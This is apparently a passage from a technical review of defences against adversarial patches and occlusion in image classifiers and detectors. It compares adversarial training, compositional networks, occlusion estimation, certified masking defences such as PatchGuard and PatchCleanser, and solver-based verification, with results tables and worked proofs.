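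Mixing the losses on its own left accuracy at 2.6%, while soft labels on their own raised it to 29.3%. The best combination used TRADES, which does both, with extra soft labels and random noise on the training images. It reached 63.0% after 50 minutes of training. A 20-round version with the same additions reached 65.5% after more than five hours. The network trained for 50 minutes had a clean accuracy of 82.5%, about seven points below that of the original 20-round TRADES network.

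Zhong and colleagues leave patches and other shaped changes to future work. Zhong and Liu's slower TRADES network was much weaker against a rewritten square than against scattered pixels, so sparse training alone isn't a reliable defense against stickers.

### Patches combined with faint noise

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains object detectors on patches and norm-bounded perturbations at once. Detectors draw a box around each object in an image and label it, so the results may not carry over to classifiers. The method places a square at random inside an object's box, divides it into 64 pieces and keeps the half with the largest gradients. The training attack changes those pieces by up to 64/255 and the whole image by up to 4/255.

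The table gives average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100, for finding people in images. The attacker optimises either a patch or a pattern that covers the person's clothes.

| Training | Patch | Clothing texture | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| l-infinity only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| square patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
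| selected pieces and faint noise | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 63.3 instead of 60.2 for the last network.)

Training on patches alone was no better than ordinary training, but norm-bounded training helped considerably, even against patterns that cover most of a person. This benefit depends on the detector. With another detector, FCOS, l-infinity training lowered the score under the patch attack from 53.9 to 29.9, while the combined method raised it to 58.0.

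Training with larger patches can weaken a model's defence, so it is not a simple way to prepare for larger attacks. When Li and colleagues doubled the width of the square training patch, the score fell from 78.3 to 63.4 against patches and from 50.8 to 24.6 against clothing textures. They suggest that large patches cover too much of the object for the network to learn from. Their tests use optimised patterns, so the effect against plain coverings and scattered pixels is unknown.

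### Networks built from parts

A compositional network changes the design instead of the training images. It uses ordinary convolutional layers to compute a feature vector f at each position i, then compares these vectors with a model of which parts each class has and where. It also has an occluder model, fitted to images without the objects of interest. Each position counts towards class y through whichever model explains it better:

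$$\text{score}(y)=\sum_i \max\big(\log p(f_i\mid y,i),\ \log p(f_i\mid \text{occluder})\big)$$

Suppose a sticker produces a feature with a log-probability of −20 under the cat model and −5 under the occluder model. The position then contributes −5 to the cat's score instead of −20. If the sticker fits no other class either, every class gets −5 and none gains an advantage. A sticker that resembles part of another class, in the right place, can still give that class an advantage.

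*Robustness Out of the Box* (Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) compared this design with an ordinary VGG network and with one trained on Rao and colleagues' patches. The comparison used photographs of objects such as cars, and attacks that use only the network's outputs. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Ordinary | Patch-trained | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| one texture patch, 10% of the image | 91.6% | 34.2% | 7.8% |
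| four patches, same total area | 95.4% | 79.5% | 24.9% |
| eight patches, same total area | 94.1% | 95.7% | 49.2% |
| one texture patch, 50% of the image | 100.0% | 96.1% | 71.8% |
| one Sparse-RS patch, 10% of the image | 99.6% | 75.4% | 18.0% |

Patch training gave no protection once the attacker split the same area into eight pieces. The compositional network, trained without any attacks, did much better.

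It did badly on traffic signs, where the signs for speed limits of 30 and 80 have nearly the same parts. Its clean accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 95.2% for the ordinary network. Cosgrove and colleagues raised it to 93.0% by making the parts more specific to each class and using an ordinary network whenever that network was at least 95% confident. These changes also raised the success rate of the Sparse-RS attack from 43.9% to 75.8%, close to the 79.4% for the patch-trained network. They did not test an attack that uses gradients, which might succeed more often.

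### Estimating how much is hidden

When nobody has designed the occluder, a system can try to find it and remove its distracting texture. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, do this in four steps:

1. Compare each part of the image with clean reference photographs and give every pixel an anomaly score between 0 and 1.
2. Choose a threshold that best separates high scores from low ones, and paint the pixels above it grey.
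3. Take the average anomaly score as an estimate of how much of the image is hidden.
4. Classify the greyed image with the network trained for that amount of occlusion.

Each network in the pool was fine-tuned on grey occlusions that cover up to a set share of the image (0%, 10%, 20% and so on). Choosing among the networks helps because each performs best when the occlusion is close to the largest size it was trained on.

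Gijzen and colleagues tested the method on images of 196 types of car behind pasted vegetation, smoke and rubble. With the method, the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of the image hidden was 18.5 points higher than for a network trained directly on vegetation occlusions, and 23.7 points higher than for one trained on clean images.

The occluder gets harder to find as it grows. Gijzen and colleagues measured how well the anomaly scores separate hidden from visible pixels, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For rubble, the result fell from 94.4 with 20% of the image hidden to 58.4 with 80% hidden. They ran no adversarial test. An attacker might design a patch that the anomaly detector scores as normal, or one that makes the detector grey out the car.

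### Why masking can certify a prediction

All the results so far depend on the attacks tried. A certificate works from a limit on what any attack could reach. In an ordinary ResNet-50, each feature in the last layer can depend on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the usual input image, so one small patch can influence nearly all of them. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, use networks whose features each see only a small region, such as 17 by 17 pixels. If these regions are r pixels wide and s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can reach at most

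$$w=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

features in each direction. With regions 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch (2% of an ImageNet photograph) reaches at most 6 by 6 features out of several hundred.

Each feature gives every class some evidence, and the defence sets negative evidence to zero. For each class, it then discards the w by w window with the most evidence for that class. The defence predicts the class with the most remaining evidence.

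Suppose the patch adds evidence e for a wrong class, which has evidence t outside the patch's window. The discarded window has the most evidence for that class, so it contains at least e. The wrong class therefore has at most t + e − e = t left, however the attacker designs the patch. The true class can lose all its evidence inside the patch's window, and then the remaining window with the most evidence for it.

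For example, there might be five features in a row and a window one feature wide. The evidence for "cat" is 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the evidence for "dog" is 1, 2, 1, 0 and 1. If the patch hits the first feature, it removes 5 from the evidence for "cat", the defence discards another 4, and 8 remains. No other patch position leaves less. The remaining evidence for "dog" can never exceed 5, so the label "cat" is certified.

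Limiting each feature to a small region of the image makes a network less accurate because it can't relate distant parts of the object. PatchGuard's best ImageNet version had 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its guarantee assumes a single patch, so it doesn't cover attacks like Gupta and colleagues' scattered strokes.

### PatchCleanser

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, moved the masks from the features to the image, which lets the defence use any classifier. They choose a set of masks such that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks in each direction, the spacing s and mask width are

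$$s=\left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{k}\right\rceil,\qquad \text{mask width}=p+s-1$$

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the spacing is 33 pixels, and each of the 36 masks is 64 pixels wide. The defence then works as follows:

1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each prediction that differs from the most common one. Keep its mask in place and add every mask in the set as a second one.
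3. If all the labels with two masks agree with the prediction, return it. If not, discard it and try the next.
4. If no prediction survives, return the most common label from step 1.

The certificate only requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including two copies of the same mask. Suppose this holds and an attacker adds a patch. Some mask covers the patch completely, and under that mask the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the classifier labels it correctly. The labels in step 1 therefore can't all be the same wrong label.

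Step 3 can't return a wrong label either, because for any first mask, one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the correct label, so the second masks can't all agree on a wrong one. If the most common label is wrong, step 2 examines the correct prediction from the first mask that covers the patch. Every second mask then also gives the correct label, so the defence returns it before reaching step 4.

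Checking the condition takes 666 passes per image, 36 with single masks and 630 with pairs of masks. Normal use takes 36 passes if the labels agree and more if they don't.

Two masks can hide 16% of the image, and many classifiers fail under them. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that, against a patch covering 2.4% of the image, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images for two normally trained networks. Training the networks on masked images raised these rates to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered the defended networks' clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Training on plain occlusions is therefore useful in combination with a certificate, although it does little against optimised patches by itself.

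### Current certified accuracies

AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because it counts only images for which no permitted patch can change the model's correct prediction. In the table, *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figures with a single round of masks. The CIFAR-10 patch is a 5 by 5 square.

| Defence | ImageNet clean | ImageNet certified, 2% patch | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified, 2.4% patch |
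|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, BagNet | 54.6% | 26.0% | 83.9% | 47.3% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% | 97.8% | 78.8% |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| CertMask, vision transformer | 84.5% | 75.5% | 98.8% | 96.4% |

CertMask, in the last row, places its masks so that at least k of them cover any patch. If the predictions disagree, it returns the label that appears exactly k times. The last row needs caution because the four theorems in the main text are about where to place the masks and do not show that this vote gives the right answer.

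Suppose k is 2 and there are ten masks. The two masks that cover the patch give "cat". If the patch controls the other eight predictions, the attacker can produce one more "cat", two "dog" and five "lorry". Only "dog" then appears exactly twice, so it wins. A real patch may not have that much control, but a certificate has to rule out this outcome.

PatchCleanser's 62.1% is therefore the safer figure to quote for ImageNet. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) also described PatchCleanser as the state of the art for classifiers that give each image one label.

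Certified accuracy is measured on clean images with known labels, but a deployed model may receive an image that already contains a patch and whose correct label is unknown. *MRCert* (2026) therefore defines a stricter "round-trip" measure, which counts an image only if the defence recovers the correct label from every patched version and can also prove each of those versions robust.

PatchCleanser's standard certificate covers one square patch up to a chosen size. The method can handle several patches or other shapes with a larger set of masks, but 20 scattered pixels would defeat the set described here. Faint noise over the whole image might also defeat it, because every masked copy would still contain most of the noise. The classifier inside PatchCleanser is usually not adversarially trained, and ordinary networks have no robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

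### Encoding occlusion for a solver

PatchCleanser certifies a classifier combined with a procedure that masks its input images. OccRob, a tool by Guo and colleagues, checks whether an occlusion can change the label that the original network assigns to an image. It uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist.

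OccRob adds the occlusion to the network as extra layers at the front. A simplified version shows how this can work. Many networks are built from weighted sums and the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and the same two operations can draw a rectangle. If its left edge is at column a and its width is w, column j is covered by the amount

$$u_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-j)-\mathrm{ReLU}(j-a-w+1)\big)$$

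This is 1 for columns inside the rectangle and 0 for those outside. A similar formula gives v for each row i. At whole-pixel positions, the mask and the occluded image are

$$m_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_j+v_i-1),\qquad x'_{ij}=x_{ij}+m_{ij}(c-x_{ij})$$

For a fixed colour c, the extended network takes only the rectangle's position as input, and the solver searches for a position where another class scores highest. If the rectangle can have any content, the network also takes an input e between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The term ReLU(e + m − 1), which equals e inside the mask and 0 outside, then replaces m × c.

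The solver either finds an occlusion that fools the network or proves that none exists within the stated limits. Each ReLU can be on or off, so adding one can double the number of combinations. This restricts the approach to much smaller networks than PatchCleanser can handle.

### When one colour is easier than many

Guo and colleagues showed that checking robustness to occlusion is NP-complete, so every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. Goyal and Dutta showed in 2026 that the difficulty can depend on the content of the occlusion, at least for binarised networks, in which every hidden neuron outputs either −1 or +1.

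Deciding whether an occlusion can change a network's label is still NP-complete when the occluding pixels can take any values. The proof turns any logical formula into a network that treats bright pixels as "true" and dark pixels as "false". Finding an occlusion that changes the label then amounts to finding values that make the formula true. The proof lets the occlusion cover the whole image, so it does not show that small patches are equally hard to check.

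With a single shade c, the problem takes only polynomial time. For a fixed position, each first-layer neuron computes mc + q, where m and q are constants, and then outputs −1 or +1. Its output therefore switches at most once, at c = −q/m. Between neighbouring switching points, no first-layer output changes, so no later output changes either. In Goyal and Dutta's example, two neurons compute 2c + 2 and 2c + 3. They switch at −1 and −1.5, which leaves three ranges of c to test.

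The list of test shades has a small gap because it contains only the switching points and one value below the lowest. A neuron that computes 1 − c is on at c = 1 and off just above it, so the list {0.9, 1} misses every shade above 1. Also testing one value between each pair of neighbouring points, and one beyond each end, closes the gap and keeps the time polynomial. For a 5 by 5 grey square on a CIFAR-10 image and 1,000 first-layer neurons, this takes at most 784 positions × 2,001 shades, or about 1.6 million forward passes.

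The shortcut depends on binary outputs, because a ReLU neuron's output can keep changing between switching points, which allows later layers to add new switching points. Even for a binarised network, a proof that covers uniform patches of every shade of grey doesn't cover a striped or optimised patch of the same size.
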